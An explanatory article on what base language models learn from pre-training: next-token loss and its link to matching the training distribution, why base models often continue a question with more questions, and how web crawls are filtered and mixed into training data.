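# What a base language model imitates: pre-training on web text and the distribution of internet documents

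## What is a base model trained to do?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, most of them from the web. Developers usually train it further to make an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, which is the product most people encounter. Only some companies also release the base model. People used to assistants are likely to find a base model odd, since it may continue a question with more questions or with a paragraph of somebody's blog. That behaviour follows fairly directly from the training task.

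### Documents and tokens

A document is one item of training text, such as the text extracted from a web page, a code file or a book. FineWeb, a public collection that the company Hugging Face built from filtered web pages, contains about 44 terabytes of text, according to Karpathy's (2025) lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*. The lecture shows several documents from FineWeb, including an article on the tornadoes of 2012 and a strange medical page about the adrenal glands.

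Before training, software splits every document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads and predicts only tokens. The list of possible tokens is fixed in advance, and GPT-4's has 100,277 entries. In that system, "hello world" becomes two tokens, the second of which includes the space. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. FineWeb contains about 15 trillion tokens.

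A special end-of-document token marks where one document ends and the next begins. Developers need it because the model trains on stretches of text with a fixed maximum length, while documents vary in length. A slide in *State of GPT* (Karpathy, 2023) shows the usual arrangement. Developers lay the documents end to end in rows, separated by this token, so one row can hold the end of one document, a whole short document, and the start of a third. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the tokens before it in the same row.

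The end-of-document token is a token like any other, so the model also learns to predict it, and so learns where documents tend to stop. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that the first token of a document has nothing before it to predict from. The remedy is to put a start token in front, so that the model's first prediction is about how documents begin.

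### How the model builds a text

Given some tokens, the model returns a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "So long and thanks for", with an imaginary vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the program drew "all", the model might then give "the" a probability of 0.77. The program repeats these steps until it draws the end-of-document token or reaches a length limit.

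This procedure is called sampling. The text supplied at the start is the prompt, and what the model adds is the continuation. Because each step is a random draw, the same prompt gives different continuations on different runs. (A setting called temperature lets the user favour likely tokens; at temperature 1 the program uses the model's probabilities as they are.)

Predicting one token at a time may sound like a much smaller thing than modelling whole documents. In fact the two are equivalent, by a basic rule of probability called the chain rule. For a document made of the tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₙ:

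P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". In the example, the probability that the next two words are "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Multiplying through to the end-of-document token gives the probability of the complete document. So a model that returns next-token probabilities assigns a probability to every possible document, and sampling from the start token onward draws documents with those probabilities.

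A prompt restricts a base model to texts that begin with that prompt. The probability of a continuation given the prompt is the probability of the prompt and continuation together, divided by the probability of the prompt alone. If the model matched its training text perfectly and the prompt came at the start of a document, this would be the share of training documents beginning with the prompt that continue that way. A base model approximates this quantity whenever it continues a prompt.

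People were generating text from its statistics before computers could do it well. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, Shannon (1948) generated imitations of English. The crudest drew letters with equal probability. Later ones used the frequencies of letters, then of pairs and triples of letters, and finally of pairs of words. For the pairs, Shannon used a book instead of a frequency table. He opened it at random, read until he found the current letter or word, wrote down whatever came next, then opened the book somewhere else and repeated the process. The word-pair version included "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which is nearly a sentence. Shannon stopped there because the next stage would have taken an enormous amount of work.

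Counting also fails for long prefixes, because a prefix of more than a few dozen words has usually occurred only once, if ever, so there are no frequencies to look up. A modern language model replaces the table of frequencies with a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The network uses the same parameters for every prefix, so what it learns from one passage changes its predictions on similar ones.

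### The loss

Training starts with random parameters, so the first predictions are random. The developers then run the network over the training text and repeatedly adjust the parameters slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. In Karpathy's example, the next token after a short stretch of web text is " post", and the untrained network gives it a probability of 3%. One adjustment might raise that to 4%. Training needs no separate signal for the wrong tokens because, as *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains, the probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of the actual token lowers the others.

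The quantity that training reduces is called the loss. For a stretch of T tokens it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log q(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

q stands for the model's probabilities. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and a lot if the model gave it a low probability. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the loss. During training, the prefix is always the real text up to that point, even if the model would have written something else. Jurafsky and Martin describe this practice as teacher forcing. When the model generates text, the tokens it has already sampled become part of the prefix.

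What kind of model has the lowest possible loss? Take one prefix, and let p(w) be the probability that token w follows it in the training distribution, meaning the probabilities with which documents are drawn during training. Over many occurrences, the average loss after that prefix is −Σ p(w) log q(w). Adding and subtracting the same term splits this into two parts:

−Σ p(w) log q(w) = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log (p(w) / q(w))

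The first term on the right is the entropy of the training distribution, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. It does not contain q, so changing the model cannot reduce it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) from the training distribution to the model's, a measure of how far apart the two are. It is never negative. Because log x is at most x − 1, minus the divergence, which is Σ p(w) log (q(w) / p(w)), is at most Σ q(w) − Σ p(w). This difference is at most zero because the p's add up to one and the q's to no more than one. The divergence is zero only if p and q are equal for every token.

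*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states the same identity for complete texts. The loss equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the true distribution, so minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's distribution over documents equals the training distribution.

Suppose, for example, that word A follows a certain prefix 70% of the time in the training text and word B follows it the other 30%. The table gives the loss, in nats, for several models that differ only in how they divide the probability between A and B.

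| Probability given to A / B | Loss | Excess over the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 99 / 1 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

The 70/30 model has a loss of −(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3) = 0.611, which equals the entropy. The 90/10 model has a loss of 0.765. It gives the more likely word the higher probability, but it has a higher loss than a model that splits the probability evenly, because its loss is large each time B appears. A model that gave B zero probability would have an infinite loss.

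On an exam, the best strategy would be to answer A every time and be right 70% of the time. The bottom three models in the table would all get that score if one took their most likely word, but their losses differ. The loss is lowest on average when a model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Sampling from the 70/30 model produces B three times in ten and matches the actual next word only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

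Nothing changes if A is true and B is a common mistake, because the formula has no term for truth or usefulness, only for what came next in the text. Jurafsky and Martin make the same point about false statements in model output, noting that this kind of training has no way to enforce correctness. The model still learns facts, because they help greatly with prediction. To put a high probability on "Virginia Woolf" after a sentence asking who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, the network has to have stored the connection somehow. But the probability it gives the correct answer will depend on how often that answer appears in documents of that kind.

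### How low the loss can go

The entropy term is a floor, and for human language it is well above zero. Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, measured it with a guessing game. A person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and learned the correct letter after each mistake. In one passage of 129 letters, 89 guesses (69%) were right, and the errors fell mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could have gone several ways. From a larger set of trials, Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter (about 0.69 nats) once the reader knows the preceding hundred letters. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, pre-training works the same way, except that the network makes the guesses and every correction also adjusts the network.

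No real model reaches the floor. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) attributes this to finite text, networks that cannot represent every distribution, and imperfect optimisation. It treats an exact match as the best possible outcome of language modelling. The decomposition here seems best read the same way, as identifying the target. How close a given model comes to that target has to be measured.

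One partial check needs only the model and some text. If a model matches its data, the average entropy of its predictions equals its loss. The 70/30 model passes, with 0.611 for both. The 90/10 model is far too confident, with an entropy of only 0.325 against a loss of 0.765. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) finds that, for the openly released OLMo 2 models, the two numbers track each other on pre-training text across model sizes, and both are lower for larger models. The check can miss errors that cancel out, so it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of texts. Still, the OLMo 2 result is roughly what one would expect if training works as the formula implies.

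### From base model to assistant

A base model has no built-in notion of a user who wants something. In *Postraining I*, lecture notes from Columbia University, Hewitt describes the interface to such a model as simply a probability distribution over what is likely to come next. Jurafsky and Martin quote an example from early work on GPT models in which the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" produced the output "The small dog crossed the road." This output is useless as a translation, but it is not an absurd guess about how some page might read.

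Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The first step generally keeps the same algorithm but replaces the web documents with conversations containing the kind of replies developers want an assistant to write. Later steps reward preferred or correct answers instead of training the model to match text. To present conversations as tokens, developers use a chat template, a set of fixed markers and role labels placed around a user's message so that the model treats it as a turn in a conversation. Karpathy notes that these markers can be new tokens that never appeared in the base model's training data.

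Many developers also add mid-training, a late stage of pre-training that uses a smaller, selected mixture of text, often including questions and answers. A model that has been through mid-training but not post-training still counts as a base model, which complicates any simple contrast between base and post-trained models.

A popular description of a base model, from Karpathy's 2025 lecture, is "basically an internet document simulator on the token level". Earlier, *State of GPT* had warned that base models are not assistants and only complete internet documents, and *Intro to Large Language Models* (Karpathy, 2023) had presented fine-tuning as the step that turns a document generator into an assistant. The word "internet" is loose, since developers filter web text heavily and mix in other sources before training. "Simulator" fits well, because sampling from the model usually produces new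 documents with approximately the same statistics as the training documents, and only sometimes a copy.

Karpathy demonstrates this with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training text ended in 2023. He prompted it with the opening of a passage about the 2024 US presidential election, with Donald Trump as the Republican candidate. In one sample, Trump's running mate was Mike Pence and their opponents were Hillary Clinton and Tim Kaine. In a second sample from the same prompt, the running mate was Ron DeSantis and the opponents were Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. Neither race took place in 2024, but the names in the first sample fit together because Trump and Pence did run against Clinton and Kaine in 2016. Once "Pence" is part of the prefix, the continuation is more likely to resemble documents about that election.

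## Why does a base model given a question continue with more questions?

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a post announcing InstructGPT, a set of models OpenAI made by post-training GPT-3. OpenAI gave InstructGPT and the base model GPT-3 the same prompt: "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." InstructGPT wrote that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth for everyone to see. GPT-3 wrote four more requests, asking for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution for a 6 year old.

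This continuation is useless as a reply, but it would fit well in another kind of document. The new requests keep the wording and audience of the first, and a teacher could easily have put all five topics on one sheet.

In a slide for his May 2023 talk *State of GPT*, Karpathy wrote that base models are not assistants and often respond to questions with more questions. His spoken example was a request for a poem about bread and cheese (Karpathy, 2023). A base model may well treat the request as one line of a document and add more lines like it.

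Karpathy's 2025 lecture, *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, has live examples from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. The results were more varied than the slide suggests:

| Prompt | What the model wrote next |
|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | Three more questions, about clouds, hurricanes and the seasons, then an advertisement for an exhibition on the history of weather forecasting |
| What is 2+2? (first run) | The answer, 4, then a short essay on objective truth and the laws of physics |
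| What is 2+2? (second run) | "Is it 4 or 22?", several more questions of that sort, then some remarks on mathematics as a human activity |
| What is 2+2? (third run) | The same question again, then standard blog text about a featured post that has no comments yet |

Smaller base models do similar things. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, call such cases "completion traps". One of their prompts asked for a creative solution to the problems of Clara, an overworked pre-med student. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B added a question about how Clara should decide what to do. Gemma-3-12B added marking rules, with partial credit for good ideas. Qwen3-8B wrote a line about enticing donors, which has nothing to do with Clara but would fit some other exercise. The researchers chose these outputs as illustrations, so they are evidence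 that the behaviour occurs and not of how often. (Many recent base models answer plain questions more readily than GPT-3 did.)

### The prompt as evidence about the page

Suppose someone finds a scrap of paper that reads only "Why is the sky blue?" and has to guess the next line. A good guess depends on where the scrap came from. On a worksheet the next line is probably another question, and in a children's encyclopedia it is probably about sunlight.

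A base model is in much the same position. Its only information about the document is the text of the prompt, and several kinds of document contain that text. Its prediction should therefore be an average over those kinds:

p(next | prompt) = Σₖ p(k | prompt) × p(next | prompt, k)

Here k runs over the kinds of document, and "next" can be the next token or the next sentence. The first factor is the probability that the document is of kind k, given the prompt. The second is the probability of the continuation in a document of that kind.

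By Bayes' rule, the first factor, p(k | prompt), is proportional to p(k) × p(prompt | k), which is how common the kind is multiplied by how often documents of that kind contain such a prompt. Worksheets are surely rarer than articles, but nearly every worksheet has bare questions and most articles do not open with one, so a bare question can still be more likely to come from a worksheet.

This formula holds for any collection of documents, however we sort them into kinds. A model that matched its training distribution would have to give probabilities that agree with the formula, whether or not the network contained anything like a list of page types.

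There is some evidence that trained networks do make this kind of inference. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) use the same formula in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, with hidden "concepts" in place of kinds. A concept is a property of a whole document that shapes all of its text. For example, short biographies on Wikipedia tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The researchers built a small artificial dataset in which a hidden concept governed each document, then trained small networks on it. The networks picked up the concept behind a prompt from a few examples and continued accordingly. This ability depended on the hidden structure being present in the training data. Real web text is much messier, so the result supports the general idea but doesn't measure what GPT-3 does.

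Which pages contain a bare question, then, and what comes after it?

| Where the question appears | What tends to follow |
|---|---|
| Quiz, worksheet or exam paper | The next question, with any answers at the end or on another page |
| List of interview, discussion or essay questions | The next question, often with no answers anywhere |
| Forum post | Why the writer wants to know, perhaps a second question, and later the replies |
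| Article with a question as its title | A date, an author's name and an introduction, with the answer some way down |
| Advertisement | More questions, then the thing for sale |
| Page of questions and answers | The answer, then the next question |

An answer usually follows a question immediately only on question-and-answer pages. Hewitt considers how a text might continue after "What year was Columbia University founded?" The model has very likely seen the date, 1754, in training. But the text might next ask the same about Princeton, or the writer might mention having long wondered about this. The text might also be an article that begins by calling this a great question. Hewitt suggests "What" as a likely next token because it would start the question about Princeton.

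A model can produce a series of questions or requests by imitating different kinds of page. GPT-3's four requests look like part of a list of exercises. Llama's questions about clouds and hurricanes turned out to open an advertisement for an exhibition, where a writer asks a few questions to interest the reader and then names the place that has the answers. After the third question, the text could still reasonably have been a worksheet or an advertisement.

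### A worked example

The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic, although researchers have measured how common some page formats are in web text. Suppose that, given a single bare question, the document is a list of questions with probability 0.40, an article with probability 0.30, a forum post with probability 0.20 and a page with answers with probability 0.10. Each kind of document has its own probability that another question comes next.

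| Kind of page | Probability after one question | Chance that a question comes next | Product | Probability after two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question list | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 | 0.79 |
| Article | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.07 |
| Forum post | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.13 |
| Page with answers | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.455 | 1.00 |

The products add up to 0.455, so the model continues with a second question about 46% of the time. A second question is the most likely outcome if the remaining 54% is split among answers, introductions, personal remarks and so on.

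Suppose that the program has drawn a second question, so that the prefix now contains two. Dividing each product by the total gives the new probabilities in the last column. The question list has gone from 40% to 79%, and the page with answers from 10% to about 1%. If each kind keeps the same chance of producing a question, the chance of a third question is

0.79 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.10 + 0.13 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.76

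After a third question, the chance of a fourth is 86%, and after a fourth, the chance of a fifth is 89%. The chance levels off at 90%, the rate at which a question in a question list is followed by another, because by then the document is almost certainly a list.

Each added question therefore makes another more likely. GPT-3 added four requests to the original one. In the example, the probability of at least four extra questions is 26%, but it would be only 4% if every step had the original 46% chance. The first random draw matters a great deal because it becomes evidence about the kind of page. This is probably also why Karpathy's three runs of "What is 2+2?" went in three directions and mostly kept going the way they had started.

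In this example, each further question multiplies the odds of a list against an article by 9 (0.90/0.10). The factor is 3 against a forum post and 18 against a page with answers. Xie and colleagues prove a similar general result for prompts made of examples. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one changes by a factor of about exp(n × r), where r is the average logarithm of the wrong concept's probability for one example divided by the right concept's. If r is negative, the wrong concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially. When the wrong concept is an article and the right one is a list, r is log(1/9), or about −2.2.

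Strings of unrelated examples are rare in ordinary documents, so the joins between them are unlikely text and can skew the model's inference about where the prompt came from. The theorem holds only if each example provides enough evidence to outweigh this effect. A list of similar questions should meet that condition easily, because such lists are common on the web. The proof also assumes that a simple random process generates the documents and that the model matches them exactly, which no real model does. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports that later researchers have extended the Bayesian account, in one case without such restrictive assumptions.

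### Why a bare instruction is an odd opening

Instructions are harder for a base model than questions. Questions are common in titles and forum posts, but very few web pages open with "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences" followed by an explanation. People mostly give each other instructions in speech, email or private messages, and any result tends to end up in a separate document. An author who has written an explanation for children would more likely call it "The moon landing for kids".

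The pages that do contain such a sentence are mostly addressed to someone who will do the work elsewhere, such as a teacher's assignment sheet or a list of writing exercises. The pupil writes the answer in an exercise book, so it never reaches the page. The request also gives an age and a length limit, which are typical of an exercise and make an article or a forum post less likely. On a sheet like that, another exercise is a very natural next line.

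*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes the mismatch as a difference between the objective of "predicting the next token on a webpage from the internet" and the objective "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, likewise calls predicting the next word "very different" from doing what the user wants. GPT-3's four requests are a good result by the first objective, the only one pre-training measures, but they clearly fail the second.

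A clearer instruction may therefore not help. Adding "please answer in full" would make the request easier for a person to follow, but it could make the text look more like an exam paper. It works better to change the prompt so that the answer is a likely next line. In the talk, Karpathy recommended starting with "Here is a poem about bread and cheese", since a page that opens that way probably continues with the poem.

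### A common outcome, not a rule

The 2023 slide also has the line "Base model does not answer questions", which is too strong. In Karpathy's demonstration two years later, the model correctly answered "What is 2+2?" on the first attempt. Fortune (2022) described the moon-landing example more carefully, saying that GPT-3 "might well" begin writing similar phrases.

Under the mixture formula, the continuation should depend on the particular question. Outside arithmetic worksheets, the question of what two and two make mostly appears where a writer wants to make a point about something else, such as truth, logic or education. Such a writer will often give the answer in the next sentence and move on to the point, which may explain why a base model would answer this question. Llama's first continuation called the question simple, gave the answer and offered it as an example of objective truth.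 The second raised doubts about the answer, but it also read like an essay on the nature of mathematics. This explanation is a guess from three samples, though it fits them better than the idea that the model tried to help and drifted off topic.

Sampling settings also affect how often the model adds another question. At temperature 1, the model in the worked example would do so 46% of the time. If the program always chose the most likely kind of continuation, it would add questions endlessly. Real programs choose tokens rather than whole sentences, so the effect is less clear-cut, but a low temperature can still make a common continuation look like the only one the model produces. A published example with a single output therefore gives little idea of how much the model's continuations vary.

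### Having an answer and giving it

People who see a base model respond to a question with more questions may conclude that it does not know the answer. The conclusion does not follow. Hewitt notes that the most likely continuation need not be the answer, even if the model has stored it. The probability that a correct answer comes next is a product of two quantities:

p(correct answer next) = p(some answer next) × p(correct | some answer next)

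The first factor concerns documents, and it can be small for reasons unrelated to the subject. The second concerns what the model has learned about the subject.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an answer directly follows the question on 2% of question lists, 20% of articles, 10% of forum posts and 90% of pages with answers. With the probabilities from the worked example, an answer comes next about 18% of the time. If 95% of those answers are correct, a test that looked only at the next sentence would give the model a score of 17%. Once a second question has appeared, the chance of an answer coming next drops to about 5%, although the model's knowledge of the subject hasn't changed.

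Sebastian Raschka also distinguishes capability from "response policy". Pre-training text includes tutorials, news articles, transcripts, debates, quoted mistakes and unanswered questions, which share no policy for responding to a question. A base model learns to continue all of them. Training doesn't separately penalize ignoring a request, so the model doesn't consistently fulfill requests.

The clearest evidence is that the same model can fail or succeed on the same question, depending on the text before it. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, Karpathy also put "Why is the sky blue?" at the end of a written conversation between a person and a helpful assistant. Llama 3.1 405B then explained that the cause is Rayleigh scattering, the scattering of sunlight by air molecules. The earlier conversation covered photosynthesis and an email to a manager, not the sky, and the parameters were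 the same in both runs. The model must therefore have been capable of giving this explanation when it generated the exhibition advertisement.

The small amount of computing used in post-training supports the same conclusion. Ouyang and colleagues report that pre-training the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work. Training it on demonstrations written by people took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning that followed took 60, together under 2% of the pre-training total. OpenAI says this process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and argues that so little training could not have taught the model much that was new.

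The preference results are harder to explain if the main problem was a lack of knowledge. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model had almost certainly stored far fewer facts, but it had a stronger tendency to do what the prompt asked. Such ratings reflect tone and format as well as substance, so they do not measure the gap in knowledge, but they suggest that for ordinary requests in 2022 the disposition to answer mattered more than a hundredfold difference in size.

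As Raschka points out, later training can also teach narrow facts and skills, so an assistant's correct answer does not prove that the base model had already learned it. A run of questions does not prove that the base model has learned the answers either. A model trained on no text about the moon landing could produce the same list of exercises as one that could describe the landing in detail.

Post-trained models can make the opposite mistake and reply to text they were meant to continue. Cheng and colleagues gave post-trained models the beginning of a sentence to complete, inside a chat template. The models sometimes commented on the scene, offered to say more or asked what the user wanted. They could presumably finish a sentence, since they learned to do that in pre-training. But half a sentence is an unusual message in a conversation, and a reply that asks about it is quite a likely next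 turn.

### Why the text runs on after an answer

Even after giving a good answer, a base model may write more questions. Sampling normally continues until the model produces the end-of-document token, and few training documents end after one answer. A page of questions and answers continues with the next question, and a forum thread continues with the next reply. After explaining Rayleigh scattering, Llama also wrote the person's next question.

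A model that keeps writing after its answer can score much lower on a test. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) describe a case at the Chinese company Baidu. After further pre-training, a model's score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, fell by 47%, to 25.14, while most of its other scores improved. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model frequently gave the correct answer and then kept writing. The end token had been left out of the loss by mistake, so training never raised its probability where a text ended. Training could only lower that probability, because a different token came next at every other position. With the end token back in the loss and the same training data, the model scored 66.44, higher than before the further training.

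A base model can also stop too early, for much the same reason. Cheng and colleagues let each model write up to 4,000 tokens, and their base models produced an end token within that limit in at least 95% of runs on every type of task, so they had learned to stop. But some of the coding prompts ended with the marker that closes a block of code, and after those the base models often wrote nothing. The researchers think the models took the marker as a sign that the document was over. To get any code, the researchers had to delete the marker from the prompts.

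## Which documents make up the distribution?

"Internet document" only loosely describes what a base model imitates. Developers discard most of the web text they download, add code, books and papers, and train on some sources several times. The loss measures how well the model predicts this mix. A kind of page that is common online can therefore be rare in the training distribution, and a small source such as Wikipedia can have a large weight.

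### From a crawl to plain text

Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a foundation has been building for 18 years. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025) puts the archive at more than 250 billion pages. Even the raw archive holds only part of what people write online, because the crawler respects robots.txt, a file that site owners use to keep crawlers out, and can't reach email, private messages or most other content behind a login.

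Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, extracted the text of all the Common Crawl files from 2013 to 2022. This gave them 200 billion documents containing 240 trillion tokens, about 1,200 tokens per document. They left out later years to avoid large amounts of chatbot-written text. Researchers use the project, usually shortened to DCLM, to compare cleaning methods: they filter the same pool in different ways, train the same kind of model on each result and compare the models' scores.

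A crawler saves pages as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. A program called an extractor then pulls out the readable text, ideally without the menus and buttons. Li and colleagues tested how the choice of extractor affects a model's average score on 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Models trained on Common Crawl's own plain-text files scored 20.7, and models trained on the output of two stricter extractors scored 24.1 and 24.5. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) shows that the extractor also affects which pages survive the later filters. Pooling the pages that survived with different extractors gave up to 71% more tokens.

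Extractors also fail to remove some boilerplate. Llama 3.1 405B once followed "What is 2+2?" with the notice about a featured post without comments. Blogging software generates such notices, and they probably got into the training text because extractors left them in.

After extraction, developers clean the text with fairly crude rules. *Dripper* (2025) lists a typical sequence: remove exact copies, detect the language, apply rules of thumb about quality, apply blocklists of addresses and words, and remove near-copies. *GneissWeb* (Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules behind C4, an early and widely used web dataset. These rules removed pages with fewer than three sentences, pages containing any word from a list of obscenities, and lines that did not end in a punctuation mark, which would include the ingredients in most recipes.

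The web is full of copies, including reprinted news stories, licence texts and pages that the crawler has saved many times. Li and colleagues say that removing them reduces how much the model memorises and leaves more varied text. Developers usually find near-copies by computing a short fingerprint of each page from its overlapping word sequences, then comparing the fingerprints. The removal is rarely complete. According to Gohari and colleagues, FineWeb's developers looked for near-copies only within each snapshot of the crawl, so a page that stayed online could appear again in the next one.

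### The quality filter

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, started with 1.64 trillion tokens from the DCLM pool. After they filtered the text with rules and removed duplicates, 200 billion tokens remained, about 12%. Many developers then apply a quality filter, usually a small classifier that scores every page, and keep only the highest-scoring pages.

The DCLM filter is a simple program that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were negative examples, which were ordinary web pages. The other half were positive examples, which came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers written mostly by GPT-4, and from high-scoring posts in Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. The filter keeps the 10% of pages that look most like the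 positive examples.

The result, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original pool.

Li and colleagues chose these positive examples because they worked best. Models with about 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 with them, 35.7 with positive examples from Wikipedia, and 37.5 with a mixture like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3. The researchers also tried PageRank, which measures how heavily other pages link to a page. In a test with smaller models, keeping the top fifth of pages by PageRank gave a score of 26.1, worse than the 27.5 with no quality filter, while the DCLM classifier gave 30.2. People's judgements of quality did not help much in choosing pages either.

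"High-quality" here therefore means that a page improves a model's scores on certain tests, whether or not people would admire it or want to read it.

FineWeb-Edu, another popular dataset, instead selects pages by educational value. Its makers had a Llama 3 model rate pages on this and trained a small classifier to reproduce the ratings. They kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Gohari and colleagues say that single-classifier filters like this one remove around 90% of the data. Their own dataset, GneissWeb, combines several milder filters and keeps about 10 trillion of the same 15 trillion tokens. Two groups can therefore start from the same pages and end up with very different distributions.

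These filters also discard useful text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the DCLM classifier the prevailing quality filter and finds that it keeps too few web pages about code. This is presumably because programming pages don't look much like instructions or Reddit explanations. Models trained on the classifier's selection were worse at predicting code than models trained on pages chosen for variety.

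### Mixing and repetition

After cleaning the web text, developers decide how much of each source to use. GPT-3 is an old example, but OpenAI published its full data mixture, and few developers of leading models do that now.

| Source | Size in tokens | Share of training text | Passes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (a smaller set of selected web pages) | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
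| First book collection | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| Second book collection | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens included less than half of the filtered crawl and more than three passes through Wikipedia. OpenAI deliberately repeated the sources it considered better, accepting a little overfitting.

The original Llama and the open RedPajama dataset used a similar recipe. About two thirds of the text came from Common Crawl, and the rest came from Wikipedia, books, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, scientific papers and GitHub code. Li and colleagues tested whether these extra sources help. Adding them to C4 raised the score by 2.2 points, but adding them to DCLM-Baseline lowered it by 1.2. Wikipedia and books may therefore no longer improve a model on these tests once the web text has been strongly filtered. The team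 still added code and mathematics when it trained its largest model.

The mixtures in recent open projects vary a lot:

- *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a mix of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of it from the web. The web text comes from DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, and the rest is code, scientific papers and mathematics.
- *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses a smaller research mixture with 40.2% filtered web text, 11.9% Reddit, 8.8% news, 8.1% books, 6.0% Wikipedia and 3.5% scientific papers. Most of the remainder is instruction data, mathematics and pages that Wikipedia cites.
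- *Motif 3* (2026) covers a much larger model, trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. About 70% of them come from a collection that the chip company NVIDIA has published. The developers changed the weights of 57 datasets continuously during training.

Many developers start from the same few public datasets, so a choice made in building one dataset can affect many models. This is especially true of DCLM-Baseline, which appears in the first two mixtures above. Some developers also add text written by other models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes adding more than 8 trillion tokens of such text.

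Reweighting can make a rare subject common in the training data. Essential AI's team labelled 23.6 billion documents by subject, page type, difficulty and quality, so that users can select pages with a simple query. By the team's count, mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl. The team then took a small model that had trained only on web text and trained it on another 80 billion tokens. The model solved 21.3% of a set of school-level word problems when those tokens came from mathematics pages in the labelled collection, compared with 4.8% when they came from more ordinary web text. Results like this explain why developers move so far from the natural proportions of the web.

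### A formula for the training distribution

The steps above combine into a simple expression. For a document d, the probability that training draws it is

P(d) ∝ c(d) × k(d) × s(d)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". c(d) is the crawl frequency, the number of copies of document d in the raw collection. k(d) is the chance that a copy survives cleaning and filtering. s(d) is the sampling weight, which reflects how many times training goes through each surviving copy.

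Most filters use a classifier with a fixed cut-off, so k, the chance of keeping a page, is close to 0 or 1. GPT-3's filter instead chose pages at random, with a chance that depended on the classifier's score. It kept a crawled page with a score between 0 and 1 with probability (2 − score)⁻⁹, which is 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5, and 0.2% for 0. OpenAI deliberately kept a few low-scoring pages so that the training text would include some that did not resemble its preferred sources.

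Suppose a Wikipedia article and a crawled page with a score of 0.5 each appeared once in the raw data. GPT-3 trained on the article an average of 3.4 times. The crawled page had a 2.6% chance of passing the filter, and training covered 44% of the pages that passed, so GPT-3 trained on it an expected 0.011 times or so. The article therefore had roughly 300 times as much weight in training as the page.

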